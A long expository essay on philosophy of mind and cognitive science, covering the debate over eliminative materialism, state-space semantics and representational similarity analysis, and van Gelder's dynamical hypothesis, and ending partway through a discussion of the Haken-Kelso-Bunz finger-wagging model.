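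They also doubt that folk psychology has stagnated. They suggest that Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries explained actions mostly by lasting character traits, whereas people today more readily appeal to circumstances and unconscious motives. In any case, ordinary people use causal generalisations without trying to discover new ones. People have judged for a thousand years that a rock broke a pot or that a camel died from lack of water, and the age of these judgements does not make them false. The history Churchland cites can also be read in folk psychology's favour, since people who stopped explaining the wind by its anger had learned where such explanations fail.

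### Irreducibility and the alchemists

According to Horgan and Woodward, Churchland's main complaint is that folk psychology will probably not reduce to neuroscience. A reduction would require laws that connect the two, such as a law that anyone who believes it is raining is in neural state N. Horgan and Woodward agree that such laws are unlikely but deny that their absence would make beliefs unreal. The philosopher Donald Davidson had proposed that each particular mental event is a particular neural event, although no laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of neural event. On his view, the belief that it is raining might be one pattern of activity in one person's brain and a different pattern in another's. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* makes a similar point with classical genetics, whose failure to reduce to molecular genetics is no reason to eliminate it.

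Davidson's proposal shows that beliefs could exist without a reduction, but it does not explain why such different patterns of activity should have similar effects on behaviour. Functionalists try to explain this by defining mental states in terms of their causes and effects instead of their physical make-up. On their view, people with different brains, or even a person and a Martian, can share a belief if their inner states are organised in the same way. A theory of neurons alone would leave out what they have in common, so it could not replace folk psychology.

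Churchland answers with a story about alchemy. One school of alchemists held that four spirits gave substances their properties, and that the spirit of mercury made metals shine and melt. In the story, an alchemist faced with modern chemistry redefines "ensouled by mercury" as a functional state, which a substance is in if it tends to reflect light, melt when heated and combine with other substances in the same state. Since many different materials could meet this definition, the alchemist concludes that chemistry describes a different level of reality and cannot displace alchemy. The same move would save the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston.

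The story shows that an abstract definition does not protect a theory from elimination, since people could have defended almost any theory with one. It doesn't show that folk psychology resembles alchemy in other respects. Churchland agrees that the best account of cognition might be functional, but he expects it to resemble folk psychology as little as modern chemistry resembles alchemy. He thinks that whatever control alchemists had over materials came more from craft than from their theory. To extend the parallel, he would have to show that people's success in predicting one another also comes from something other than the truth of folk psychology.

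### Prediction and real patterns

Jerry Fodor and others argue that the best explanation of this success is that folk psychology is roughly true and people really have beliefs. Eliminativists reply that people tend to overlook the failures of a familiar theory until they have an alternative, and that believers in phlogiston also thought their theory was successful.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a position between the two. His "intentional stance" is the strategy of treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what is rational given them. He argues that this strategy succeeds because it picks out a real pattern, which need not be a pattern of sentences in the brain.

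Dennett holds that data contain a pattern if one can describe them in fewer bits than a full list would take. Suppose a picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong colour, one can instead state the rule and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any of the 900 dots, so the exceptions take only 90 bits. The pattern is real despite the errors. But if each dot has an even chance of being the wrong colour, no description will on average be shorter than the full list, and there is no pattern.

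Dennett extends the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. This rule predicts the whole grid perfectly. In principle, about 10 trillion cells could be arranged to form a self-reproducing machine containing a general-purpose computer, which can play chess. Someone who recognised the chess player could predict its next move by working out the best move, instead of computing trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction might be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might damage it. But it would take vastly less effort, as it does when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at them.

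Such a pattern can exist without explicit rules inside the system, just as birds' wings conform to aerodynamic principles that the birds do not represent. Dennett therefore thinks Fodor goes beyond the evidence when he infers an inner language from our success in predicting people. Dennett likes Churchland's idea that sentences are projections of a more complex state, since words are discrete and make the state look sharper than it is. But Churchland also expects neuroscience to provide a better pattern, which Dennett calls a hunch. A complete description of the neurons would predict more than folk psychology does, but it might be so long that nobody could use it.

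Van der Burg and Eardley develop this worry. Churchland expects neuroscience to improve social life, so people would need to be able to use it in conversation. But engineers kept using Newton's terms after physicists accepted Einstein's theory, and ordinary people may be unable to handle a theory of billions of neurons without changes to their own brains. If so, Churchland's argument depends on such changes being possible, but he presents them only as an interesting consequence. This objection concerns everyday use, and Churchland allows that beliefs could lose their place in science while people went on talking about them as before.

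Dennett holds that when two accounts of a person's beliefs predict her behavior equally well, there may be no further fact about which is correct. Suppose that Brown and Jones attribute somewhat different beliefs to Ella. Both usually predict her correctly and treat their remaining errors as noise. They sometimes disagree about what she will do, even over a momentous decision, yet they may be equally successful overall. The two sensible readings of the adding circuit, by contrast, agreed about every output voltage.

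Horgan and Woodward object to Dennett's earlier comparison of beliefs to idealised fictions, arguing that one cannot treat beliefs as fictions and also say that beliefs cause actions. Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, reports that Dennett came to regret calling his view "instrumentalism" and described himself as a sort of realist. In 1991 Dennett defended the causal power of beliefs with the example of a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people would understand it, and changing what it means to passers-by would affect the crowd's size more than changing its colour. The example suggests that we can use descriptions of people's beliefs to guide interventions as well as forecasts, though these descriptions do not identify which brain states produce the effect.

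### Norms of rationality

Another objection is that folk psychology also includes norms for how people ought to think. Someone who believes that the shop is shut on Sundays and that today is Sunday ought to conclude that the shop is shut. If they don't, we say they made a mistake rather than reject the principle. A description of neurons covers only what happens. Since we define rationality in terms of beliefs and desires, the objection goes, no such description could replace these norms.

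Churchland has three answers. First, the generalisations of folk psychology are no more normative in themselves than the law relating a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume. They rely on logic in the way that the gas law relies on arithmetic. We happen to value most of the patterns they describe, but not all of them. For instance, people who lose what they want most are usually shattered. Second, folk psychology describes only a minimal kind of rationality, so one can't blame its failures on people falling short of an ideal. Third, language is a late and specialised skill of a brain that could already do a great deal, so the basic standards of good thinking may have little to do with sentences. He expects a mature neuroscience to restate those standards at a deeper level.

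The comparison with gases shows that we can use folk psychology purely to describe, but it doesn't account for our use of folk psychology to judge people's thinking. When a gas at high pressure departs from the law, physicists say that the law is inaccurate there. When a person reasons badly, we can say that the person is mistaken. The promised restatement of the norms has to account for this difference. Churchland suggests that we will value some kinds of brain activity because they are more efficient or reliable. But a process is reliable only if it tends to get something right, so we need to say what counts as right, and one way to do that is to say what the brain's states are about. His answer may therefore remove beliefs and sentences from the norms of thinking but still depend on semantic description.

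### Can an eliminativist believe eliminativism?

Many critics argue that eliminativism refutes itself. They say that sincerely asserting something requires believing it, so anyone who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one. In the version Churchland discusses, the eliminativist's statement is meaningless unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If eliminativism is true, these states do not exist, so the statement is meaningless and cannot be true.

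His reply, which he credits to Patricia Churchland, imagines a similar argument in the seventeenth century, when people thought that a "vital spirit" distinguished living things from dead ones. Someone denies that vital spirit exists. A critic answers that if this were true, the speaker would be dead and his words would be meaningless. The critic has assumed the theory of life that the speaker rejects. Similarly, critics of eliminativism assume that meaning and assertion depend on beliefs, which is part of what eliminativists dispute.

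The reply defeats the claim that eliminativism is incoherent. The sentence "there are no beliefs" does not contradict itself, and critics can prove that asserting it requires a belief only by relying on folk psychology. But the reply doesn't show that there are no beliefs. Eliminativists still need to explain, without appealing to belief, what makes an utterance an assertion that others can agree or disagree with, just as biologists eventually explained life without appealing to vital spirit.

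In 1990, Paul Boghossian raised a harder version of the problem by arguing that the reasons for denying that beliefs have content apply equally to sentences. But calling folk psychology false makes a semantic claim about its sentences. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that this argument also begs the question, because it relies on a theory of meaning in terms of truth that many eliminativists reject. They thought the difficulty of finding another theory makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent. The difficulty is greatest for someone who wants to abandon semantic description altogether. A theorist who rejects only beliefs, and accepts that sentences or brain states represent things, can still say that folk psychology is false.

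### From elimination to revision

Few philosophers have accepted the original thesis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes the existence of propositional attitudes as disputed but widely accepted. One critic of the thesis, Stich, had once argued that beliefs might not exist, but in the 1990s he concluded that there is no principled way to decide how wrong a theory must be before we say that the things it describes don't exist. If he is right, there may be no answer to whether errors in folk psychology would mean that beliefs don't exist or only that it misdescribes them. This is as much a problem for defenders of belief as for eliminativists.

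It may be easier to decide whether scientists should use the concept. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) distinguish the claim that folk psychology is seriously mistaken from the claim that a mature science of the mind will not refer to its states. Scientists can drop a category even if its members are real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of weeds, which exist but are not a useful category for botanists. Paul Griffiths makes a similar case against "emotion", which he thinks groups states with different underlying mechanisms, such as automatic fear and more thoughtful jealousy. Likewise, people could have beliefs even if psychologists had good reason to classify mental states differently.

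In *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism*, Tümkaya (2022) argues that the Churchlands' view survives most of the standard objections, but presents it largely as methodological advice that psychologists should not let folk psychology determine their categories. According to Tümkaya, the Churchlands themselves thought "revisionary materialism" would have been a more accurate name. People still talk about water after learning its molecular structure, and they may likewise keep talking about beliefs, though with a changed understanding of what the word means.

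Tümkaya also concedes that critics are right to ask for a concrete alternative to the language of belief, and that the neurocomputational successor is still quite underdeveloped for higher-level cognition. This is a serious limitation, because folk psychology is most useful for explaining things like why someone changed jobs or broke a promise. A neurocomputational account of how people catch a ball may be far better than anything folk psychology offers, but it does not explain cases like these.

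## Vectors, maps and state spaces as an alternative to sentences

In Churchland's later account of the mind, the brain represents things with patterns of activity across many neurons rather than with sentences. No part of the pattern that represents a cat, for example, works like a word. One can write the pattern as a vector, a list with one firing rate per neuron, and plot it as a point in state space. Two states have similar contents if their points lie close together, and a concept is a region of the space. Philosophers call this theory state-space semantics.

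Churchland uses faces to illustrate a state space. In his example, which *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) describes, each axis measures a feature that affects how alike two faces look, such as the width of the nose. Churchland draws three axes but thinks the human brain probably uses at least twenty. If the axes are right, people should judge faces that lie close together to be alike, and experimenters can test this.

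Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, point out that the theory fits some psychological evidence well. It explains why people largely agree about which things are similar, why they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, and why some members of a category seem more typical than others. For example, a robin could be near the middle of the region for birds and a penguin near its edge.

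### Three neurons and four pictures

Suppose an experimenter shows an animal four pictures and records three of its neurons, with these firing rates in Hz:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Dog | 15 | 20 | 40 |
| Van | 34 | 22 | 6 |
| Bus | 39 | 32 | 16 |

To find the distance between two patterns, one subtracts them neuron by neuron, squares the differences, adds the squares and takes the square root. The cat and dog patterns differ by 5, 10 and 10, so their distance is √(25 + 100 + 100) = 15. The cat and van patterns differ by 24, 12 and −24, so their distance is √1296 = 36. Researchers at the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, likewise compare the responses to each pair of stimuli and collect the results in a dissimilarity matrix:

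| | Cat | Dog | Van | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 15 | 36 | 39 |
| Dog | 15 | 0 | 39 | 36 |
| Van | 36 | 39 | 0 | 15 |
| Bus | 39 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

The matrix separates the animals from the vehicles, but neuron 2 alone would not, because its response to the dog is closer to its response to the van than to its response to the cat. If a picture of a fox produces the pattern (12, 14, 34), its point is 6 from the cat, 9 from the dog and more than 36 from either vehicle. It falls in the animal region, although the experimenter never used a fox to find that region.

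In a second animal, two recorded neurons respond to the cat with (10, 10), to the dog with (10, 25), to the van with (46, 10) and to the bus with (46, 25). The first of these neurons has one rate for animals and another for vehicles, whereas no neuron in the first brain responds equally to any two of the pictures. Yet all six distances are the same as before. This is possible because the first brain's four points happen to lie in a plane, which can be laid flat on two axes without stretching.

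Representational similarity analysis uses a matrix that records how much the patterns of activity differ for each pair of stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, use "representational geometry" to mean the arrangement that this matrix describes. The matrix leaves out what each neuron does. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, this allows researchers to compare one animal with another, or a brain area with a layer of an artificial network.

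Researchers disagree about how much more to leave out. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, describe the topology of the points, which depends much less on exact distances than on which patterns are neighbours. *The topology of representational geometry* (2025) argues that comparing distances pair by pair misses the shape of the whole space, such as whether the points form a ring. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature on measuring how alike two neural systems are "hopelessly replete with competing methods". Two brains may therefore be similar by one measure but not by another.

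### Whose dimensions?

In 1992 Fodor and the philosopher Ernie Lepore objected that Churchland's theory still relies on identity of meaning, which he had hoped to replace with similarity of meaning. On his account, two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. But two people have the same space only if its dimensions are the same, and these have to be dimensions of meaning, such as the width of a nose. To compare two people's concepts, we therefore need to know when a dimension in one person's space means the same as a dimension in the other's.

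How well distance in a state space represents similarity depends on the choice of dimensions. Fodor and Lepore point out that if we replace the width of the nose with the weight of the face's owner, distances will no longer predict which faces look alike. People's dimensions may also differ because their beliefs differ. Suppose one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first can place Nebraska on a dimension, distance from Guadalajara, that the second lacks, and we can't tell from the geometry how much this matters.

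Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity could replace identity in explaining what people do. Someone who wants a diamond, and believes that a certain shop sells diamonds, will tend to go there. If the shop sells only imitation diamonds, the generalisation no longer applies, however similar the imitations are. They add that much of cognition consists in responding differently to similar situations, such as a landscape with a tiger and the same landscape without one.

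State-space semantics partly answers this because it identifies concepts with regions, so two nearby points can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. A buyer's states for diamonds and for imitations could be close together and still lead to different actions. But then the boundary explains the action, rather than the distance, so the theorist has to specify what makes two people's boundaries the same.

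### Comparing distances across networks

Laakso and Cottrell answer the 1992 objection with a way to compare two spaces without matching their dimensions. They propose that points in two spaces represent the same thing if each has the same pattern of distances to the other points in its own space. To compare two networks, they give both the same stimuli, measure the distance between every pair of activity patterns within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. A correlation of 1 means that the distances in one network are an exact linear function of those in the other. The two brains in the example have a correlation of 1, and still would if every firing rate in one of them doubled.

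They tried the method on small artificial networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample came with measurements of light at twelve wavelengths. The networks received this information in four different codes, which Laakso and Cottrell compare to the sensory systems of different species:

- twelve numbers between 0 and 1;
- the same readings as 96 binary digits;
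- a "bump" of activity across five input units for each reading;
- only the sample's place in the list, written as three digits.

The last code carried some information about colour because the list was in colour order. For each code, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks from different random starting weights, each with three hidden units between its inputs and outputs. They then compared the networks' patterns of activity across these hidden units.

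Correlations between networks that used the same code were above 0.87. Across the first three codes, they were all above 0.8, and they were somewhat lower between these networks and those that received only list positions. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units and again reported similar representations. So networks can arrange the same stimuli in much the same way even when their units do not correspond one to one.

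Part of this agreement was already present in the inputs. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the codes to differ, but input distances in the first and third correlated almost perfectly before any training. The binary code is better evidence, since its input distances correlated at only about 0.6 with those of the other two. The trained networks also grouped colours much as people do, which the inputs did not.

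Networks trained on the same task don't always develop the same geometry. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method to many more networks. Networks that categorised colours developed consistent structures that matched human judgements of colour. But those that categorised faces sometimes differed from one another, and their arrangements could reflect artificial relations rather than the similarities people see. The colour result therefore depends partly on the task and may not hold for concepts like promising or owning a house.

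Churchland considered Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that he had confused neural space, whose axes correspond to neurons, with semantic space, whose axes correspond to properties that things can have. A method for matching states across brains with different numbers of neurons does not show that the matched states have the same content. Two people might agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, while one of them also thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts of rocks would match on those three dimensions, but most of us would still hesitate to call the concepts similar.

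A later reply is that clusters of points carry meanings and individual axes don't. Two networks with different numbers of hidden units can sort the same samples into the same clusters, so an extra unit need not add a dimension of meaning. This answers the complaint about numbers of neurons. On this view, Laakso and Cottrell's test is also stricter than necessary, because two networks with the same clusters in different arrangements could get a low score. But the theorist still has to say what each cluster represents. This is easy in the colour networks, because the modellers decided that one output would mean "red" and trained the network until it mostly got red samples right. Nobody has labelled the outputs of an animal's brain, so for animals the theorist has to appeal to something else, such as what evolution or learning selected the responses for.

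### Circuits or populations

State spaces have also changed what some neuroscientists count as an explanation. On the "Sherringtonian" view, named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, we explain cognition by finding which neurons connect to which and what each does to the signals it receives. On the "Hopfieldian" view, named after John Hopfield, who worked on distributed networks, we explain it by describing how the activity of a population moves through a representational space, or how one space maps onto another. A memory might be an attractor in the space, and a decision might be a path that ends in one of two regions. Hopfieldians accept that neurons and synapses produce this activity, but they use them to explain the space, and use the space to explain cognition.

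The standard Sherringtonian example is a task in which a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, some of which drift in the same direction, and then looks in that direction. Neurons in visual area MT respond to motion in particular directions. They send signals to neurons in the parietal cortex, whose firing rates rise as evidence accumulates. When one group's rate reaches a threshold, the monkey moves its eyes. Identifiable cells with identifiable connections carry out each stage. But many of the parietal neurons don't individually show this gradual rise, which appears only when researchers combine their activity, and other experiments have challenged the parietal cortex's role in the decision.

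Hopfieldian explanations are more natural when neurons respond to combinations of things. Suppose a monkey must look left if exactly one of two cues appeared, and right if both or neither did. If one neuron responds to each cue, the four cases are the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The two "left" cases are opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A third neuron that fires only when both cues appeared adds a dimension and moves the last point to (1, 1, 1). A cell can then separate the cases by adding the first two rates and subtracting twice the third, which gives 1 in both "left" cases and 0 in both "right" cases.

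Recordings from monkeys suggest that such dimensions matter to behaviour. In one experiment, researchers recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex while monkeys had to remember two images in order. The population's activity varied in fewer independent ways on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the contribution of responses to combinations. No single neuron has a dimensionality of this kind, so the explanation has to include the population. But the result is a correlation, and something else, such as a lapse of attention, could have caused both the lower dimensionality and the mistakes. Experiments that control population activity directly can test whether lower dimensionality causes mistakes.

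A Sherringtonian can accept population codes so long as each neuron has a definite role in them, and can point out that some single cells separate all four cases in the cue task. Hopfieldians reply that a brain would need a dedicated circuit for every such combination, which is impractical. They also doubt that single cells could carry a complex content such as *snow is white*. They think it is implausible that one cell represents the whole thought, and if separate cells stand for "snow" and "white", no single cell represents it. The dispute about whether Smolensky's patterns have parts raises a similar problem, but here the defenders of patterns use that problem against individual units.

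The Sherringtonian view does better where wiring is specific and stable, as in spinal reflexes and the sense organs. Some single neurons also have striking responses, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Hopfieldians say that these responses emerge from the population as it learns to track position. That may be how grid cells arise, but predicting what will happen if a particular connection fails still requires knowing the wiring, because two systems with different wiring can follow the same path through state space, as the two brightness circuits did.

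Older structures such as the brainstem may therefore need Sherringtonian explanations, while more flexible parts of the cortex may need Hopfieldian ones. In any case, a Hopfieldian system has to receive signals from the eyes and send signals to the muscles through Sherringtonian circuits.

### Does the brain contain maps?

A road map represents a region by sharing its structure. Each dot corresponds to a town, and a dot to the left of another corresponds to a town further west. Many philosophers think some neural states represent in this way, and call these states structural representations. The idea appeals to those who want mechanistic explanations, which show how a system's parts and their activities produce a phenomenon. The layout of a map, unlike the shape of a mental sentence, both determines how the map represents the terrain and affects where its user ends up, so the map's content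 seems to have a causal role.

Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, argues that nobody has found such structures in the brain. He takes over a widely used definition with four conditions, each of which a structural representation has to meet:

1. It is structurally similar to its target. Its parts correspond one to one to parts of the target, and a relation among its parts mirrors a relation among the target's parts.
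2. This similarity guides action, so that a better match makes success more likely.
3. It can do so when the target isn't affecting it, as when someone in Buenos Aires plans a trip with a map of Tokyo.
4. Its user can detect its errors, for instance by getting lost.

A single neuron's firing rate is an unlikely candidate, because it has no obvious parts to match with the parts of a face or a bar of light. Maps on the surface of the cortex look much more promising. Neighbouring neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, and a strip of cortex that handles touch is laid out roughly like the body. Facchin's first objection is that this layout doesn't guide action. The animal would behave the same if its neurons were rearranged but kept all their connections and responses.

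He supports this with an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues, who fitted rats with infrared sensors connected to the brain's touch area. In some rats the connections followed the body's layout, so that a sensor at the front fed the part for the head, and in others they didn't. All the rats eventually discriminated infrared lights about equally well, but those with matching connections learned faster. This looks like a case of better similarity making success more likely, at least for a while. Facchin doubts that the second condition should apply only during learning. The experiment also changed which inputs each neuron received, so it didn't test the effect of layout alone.

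Defenders can reply that the important relation is functional rather than spatial. In the rat hippocampus, cells that tend to activate one another respond to places that are close together. Changing those links would change what the rat does, wherever the cells are. Facchin accepts that his first objection may not apply here, but he also objects that neurons rarely correspond to just one thing. Hippocampal "place" cells also respond to odours, touch and the timing of events, and MT neurons respond to a stimulus's position, size, speed and depth as well as its direction. Defenders answer that a map can be useful without being exact, as metro maps are even though they distort distances. Facchin replies that a map can still work if one dot stands for both Paris and Rome, but not if almost every dot stands for several cities.

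This second objection works best against maps made of single neurons. The neurons in the worked example also responded to all four pictures, but each picture had its own pattern. A defender can therefore treat whole patterns as the parts that correspond to things in the world, with the distances between patterns reflecting how similar those things are.

Facchin agrees that such similarities exist. He objects that a population of neurons can produce only one pattern of activity at a time, whereas a map has all its dots at once. The full set of possible patterns is an abstraction, and a mechanism can't have an abstraction as one of its parts. Some philosophers, including Nicholas Shea, allow a structural representation to be a collection of representations, but Facchin thinks this gives up on mechanistic explanation. The lasting connections between neurons are concrete and all present at once,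 but each helps store many contents, so they don't correspond one to one with the things represented.

Facchin's argument works only if the parts of a representation must exist at the same time. He mentions recent accounts on which a thing's constituents can be spread over time, but sets them aside for lack of space. If one of those accounts is right, his objection to activation spaces fails. Even if none is right, the similarity between a set of patterns and a set of things might, as he allows, determine what each pattern represents. His argument is therefore compatible with state-space semantics, and is a problem mainly for those who want a neural map to be a single component of a mechanism, like a valve in a pump.

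### From distances to contents

A set of distances is a mathematical description. It becomes more informative when someone labels the points with the pictures that produced them, but the distances alone don't determine which label belongs to which point. The four points in the example form a rectangle. If we swap the labels "cat" and "dog" and also swap "van" and "bus", every distance stays the same. Of the 24 ways to label the points with the four pictures, four fit the matrix perfectly. In a less regular arrangement, only one labelling with these pictures might fit, but any other four things with the same pattern of similarities would fit too.

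Even with the right labels, it may be unclear which features the patterns track. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how researchers who use representational similarity analysis can draw incorrect conclusions about mechanisms, particularly when they compare brains with artificial networks. Suppose that all the pictures of animals have grass in the background and all the pictures of vehicles have a road. One system could respond to the animals and vehicles and another to the backgrounds, and both could produce the same similarity matrix. Unless researchers test the systems with a picture such as a cat on a road, they could wrongly conclude that both represent animals.

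Facchin discusses a related problem. The patterns for a smiling face and a puppy may be similar because the person likes both. That similarity comes from evaluating them and may not be part of how the brain represents either one. Researchers can't separate these possibilities using the distances alone, but they can with suitable experiments.

Churchland responds by adding causal relations between brain states and the world. Fodor and Lepore ask why he would then need the geometry. If causal links to red things give one representation its content, then links to dogs could do the same for another, and its position in a space would be irrelevant. One possible answer is that the causal link helps to determine that a pattern is about dogs, while the pattern's position in the space explains why the animal treats a fox more like a dog than like a bus. The geometry would then help a great deal in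 predicting behaviour, but it wouldn't determine what the states are about.

A causal link is also not enough to account for error. Suppose a van in thick fog produces the pattern (12, 14, 34), which is in the region for animals. The fog and the van caused the pattern, and its distances from the other points are the same as if a fox had caused it. Calling it a mistake requires the further claim that the region stands for animals even when something else activates it. Some defenders of the Hopfieldian view ask for evidence that a pattern can occur without its usual cause, for instance that the pattern for aeroplanes also appears when someone plans or remembers a flight. This is one of several proposed tests for neural representation. Passing it would show that the pattern doesn't depend on a plane being in view, but researchers would still have to find out whether the person uses it to think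 about planes.

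## Dynamical models that do without representation

State-space semantics uses the geometry of brain activity to specify what the activity represents. Other researchers use similar mathematics to explain behaviour, writing equations for how a few quantities change, but they make no claim about what the quantities stand for. Many of them draw on the dynamical hypothesis, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder developed in the 1990s as an alternative to the view that people are digital computers.

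### The dynamical hypothesis

Van Gelder sums up his view as the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, and he divides it into two hypotheses. The "nature hypothesis" is that for every kind of cognitive performance by people or other animals, such as choosing between two jobs, some of the agent's changing properties form a dynamical system, and the performance is the behaviour of that system. The "knowledge hypothesis" is that researchers can and should understand these performances by building dynamical models and analysing them in terms of attractors, paths through a state space and other concepts from dynamics.

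Mathematicians define dynamical systems in many ways, and on the broadest definitions anything that changes is one. Van Gelder uses a narrower definition, on which a system is dynamical to the extent that its behaviour depends on distances between its states or between moments in time. The brightness circuit qualifies. When its steady rate is 50 Hz, a rate of 70 Hz falls back twice as fast as a rate of 60 Hz, because it is twice as far from 50. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, generally does not qualify. Its next step depends on which symbol is on the tape, but not on any distance between symbols. Its steps come in an order, but the length of time between them does not affect what the machine does.

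One objection is that the hypothesis is trivial, since every brain is a dynamical system at some level, and so is a laptop's circuitry. Van Gelder answers that his claim concerns the highest level relevant to explaining the performance. When a laptop calculates someone's taxes, that level is digital, even though its voltages change smoothly. He claims that when a person chooses a job, the relevant level is itself a set of interacting quantities. He presents this as a hypothesis that experiments could show to be false.

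The hypothesis does not rule out representations. One of van Gelder's examples is Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend's model of decision making. In this model, a person's preference for each option rises and falls as attention moves among the possible gains and losses, until one preference crosses a threshold and the person acts. The numbers in the equations are about options and outcomes, so the model has a semantic description as well as a mathematical one. Van Gelder allows that states, attractors, trajectories and even parameter settings can be representations. But unlike a digital computer, a dynamical system need not have any interpretable states.

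Antirepresentationalism, the view that the best explanations of cognition do not mention representations, is therefore a further claim. Van Gelder describes its supporters among dynamical modellers as a small but influential group. He thinks dynamics helps their case because it lets them build working models without having to assign a meaning to any part. His most famous example of such a system is the governor of a steam engine.

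### The Watt governor

Early factory owners used steam engines to drive machines such as looms, which need a steady speed. But an engine slows down when someone connects another loom, and speeds up when the pressure in the boiler rises. Someone or something has to keep adjusting the valve that lets in the steam. Van Gelder imagined how a designer might build a computing device for this job. It would repeat the following steps:

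1. Measure the speed of the flywheel, the heavy wheel that the engine turns.
2. Compare this speed with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, then calculate the change in pressure needed and the valve adjustment that would produce it.
4. Adjust the valve.

James Watt's governor regulates the engine's speed without any of these calculations. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each holding a metal ball at its end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outward and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

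The equation of motion for the arms is that of a pendulum on a rotating support:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine and nω is the speed of the spindle. The acceleration due to gravity is g, the length of the arms is l, and r measures the friction in the hinges. The three terms on the right describe, in order, the rotation pushing the arms outward, gravity pulling them down, and friction slowing them whichever way they move.

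If the arms are half a metre long and g is 10 metres per second squared, g/l is 20. When the spindle turns at 5 radians per second, the outward and downward terms cancel at cos θ = 20/25, or about 37 degrees. If the spindle speeds up to 6 radians per second while the arms are still at 37 degrees, the outward term rises from 12 to 17.3 and the downward term stays at 12, so the arms accelerate outward. They eventually settle at about 56 degrees, where cos θ = 20/36. Without friction, they would swing back and forth around that angle forever.

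A second equation describes the engine. The engine's speed rises when the turning force from the steam exceeds the resistance from the looms, and falls when the resistance is greater. The steam depends on the valve, which depends on the arm angle θ. The arm angle therefore affects the equation for the engine, and the engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms. Two systems are coupled when they influence each other's rates of change.

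The governor matches the supply of steam to the load, but it does not hold the engine at exactly the same speed. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. This requires the arms to hang lower and the spindle to turn more slowly, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed for each extra loom. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that van Gelder and many others are therefore not quite right to describe the governor as keeping the engine at a constant speed. Engineers did not build controllers that could hold a quantity at exactly the chosen value until the 1920s.

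Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, sets out five differences that van Gelder saw between the computing governor and Watt's governor. First, only the computing governor contains representations of speed and pressure. Second, it consists of specialised parts that pass these representations to one another. Third, it measures, calculates and acts in turn, whereas Watt's does everything at once. Fourth, its steps can take any amount of time as long as they finish soon enough, but the arms of Watt's governor move in time with the engine. Finally, an algorithm is the natural way to describe the computing governor, while Watt's is better described with differential equations.

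Wheeler notes that several of these differences depend on the claim about representations. If nothing in Watt's governor is a representation, then no part of it can pass representations on or calculate with them, in van Gelder's sense of these terms. Van Gelder denied that the governor contains representations because he thought the idea of a representation was too simple to describe how the arms and the engine affect each other, not because he thought the governor was too simple to have them. Although he didn't think the governor had a mind, he suggested that animals' brains might work more like Watt's device than like the computing one, since animals also constantly interact with surroundings that change as they act.

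### Two wagging fingers

The governor is only an analogy for cognition, but dynamical modellers also study people. Someone who wags both index fingers slowly, at the same pace, can comfortably do so in two ways. In the in-phase pattern, both fingers move toward the middle of the body and then both move away. In the antiphase pattern, one finger moves in while the other moves out. As the person speeds up, the antiphase pattern becomes unsteady, and eventually the fingers slip into phase. When the person slows down again, the antiphase pattern becomes possible only at a pace somewhat below the one at which it collapsed. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis.

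Haken, Kelso and Bunz modelled this behaviour in 1985 with a single variable, the relative phase φ. It measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle, so it is 0 for in-phase movement and π, or half a cycle, for antiphase. In its simplest form, the equation is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive numbers. The modellers assume that b/a falls as the fingers speed up.

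Both sines are zero when φ is 0 or π, so either pattern can continue if nothing disturbs it. A pattern is stable if a small shift ε in φ shrinks over time. Near π, the first term is approximately aε and the second −4bε, so the shift changes at the rate (a − 4b)ε. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, this rate is −ε, so the shift shrinks and the fingers return to antiphase. With b = 0.2, it is 0.2ε, so even a tiny shift grows until the fingers are in phase. The antiphase pattern is stable only if b/a is greater than 1/4. Near 0, the shift changes at the rate −(a + 4b)ε, so it always shrinks.

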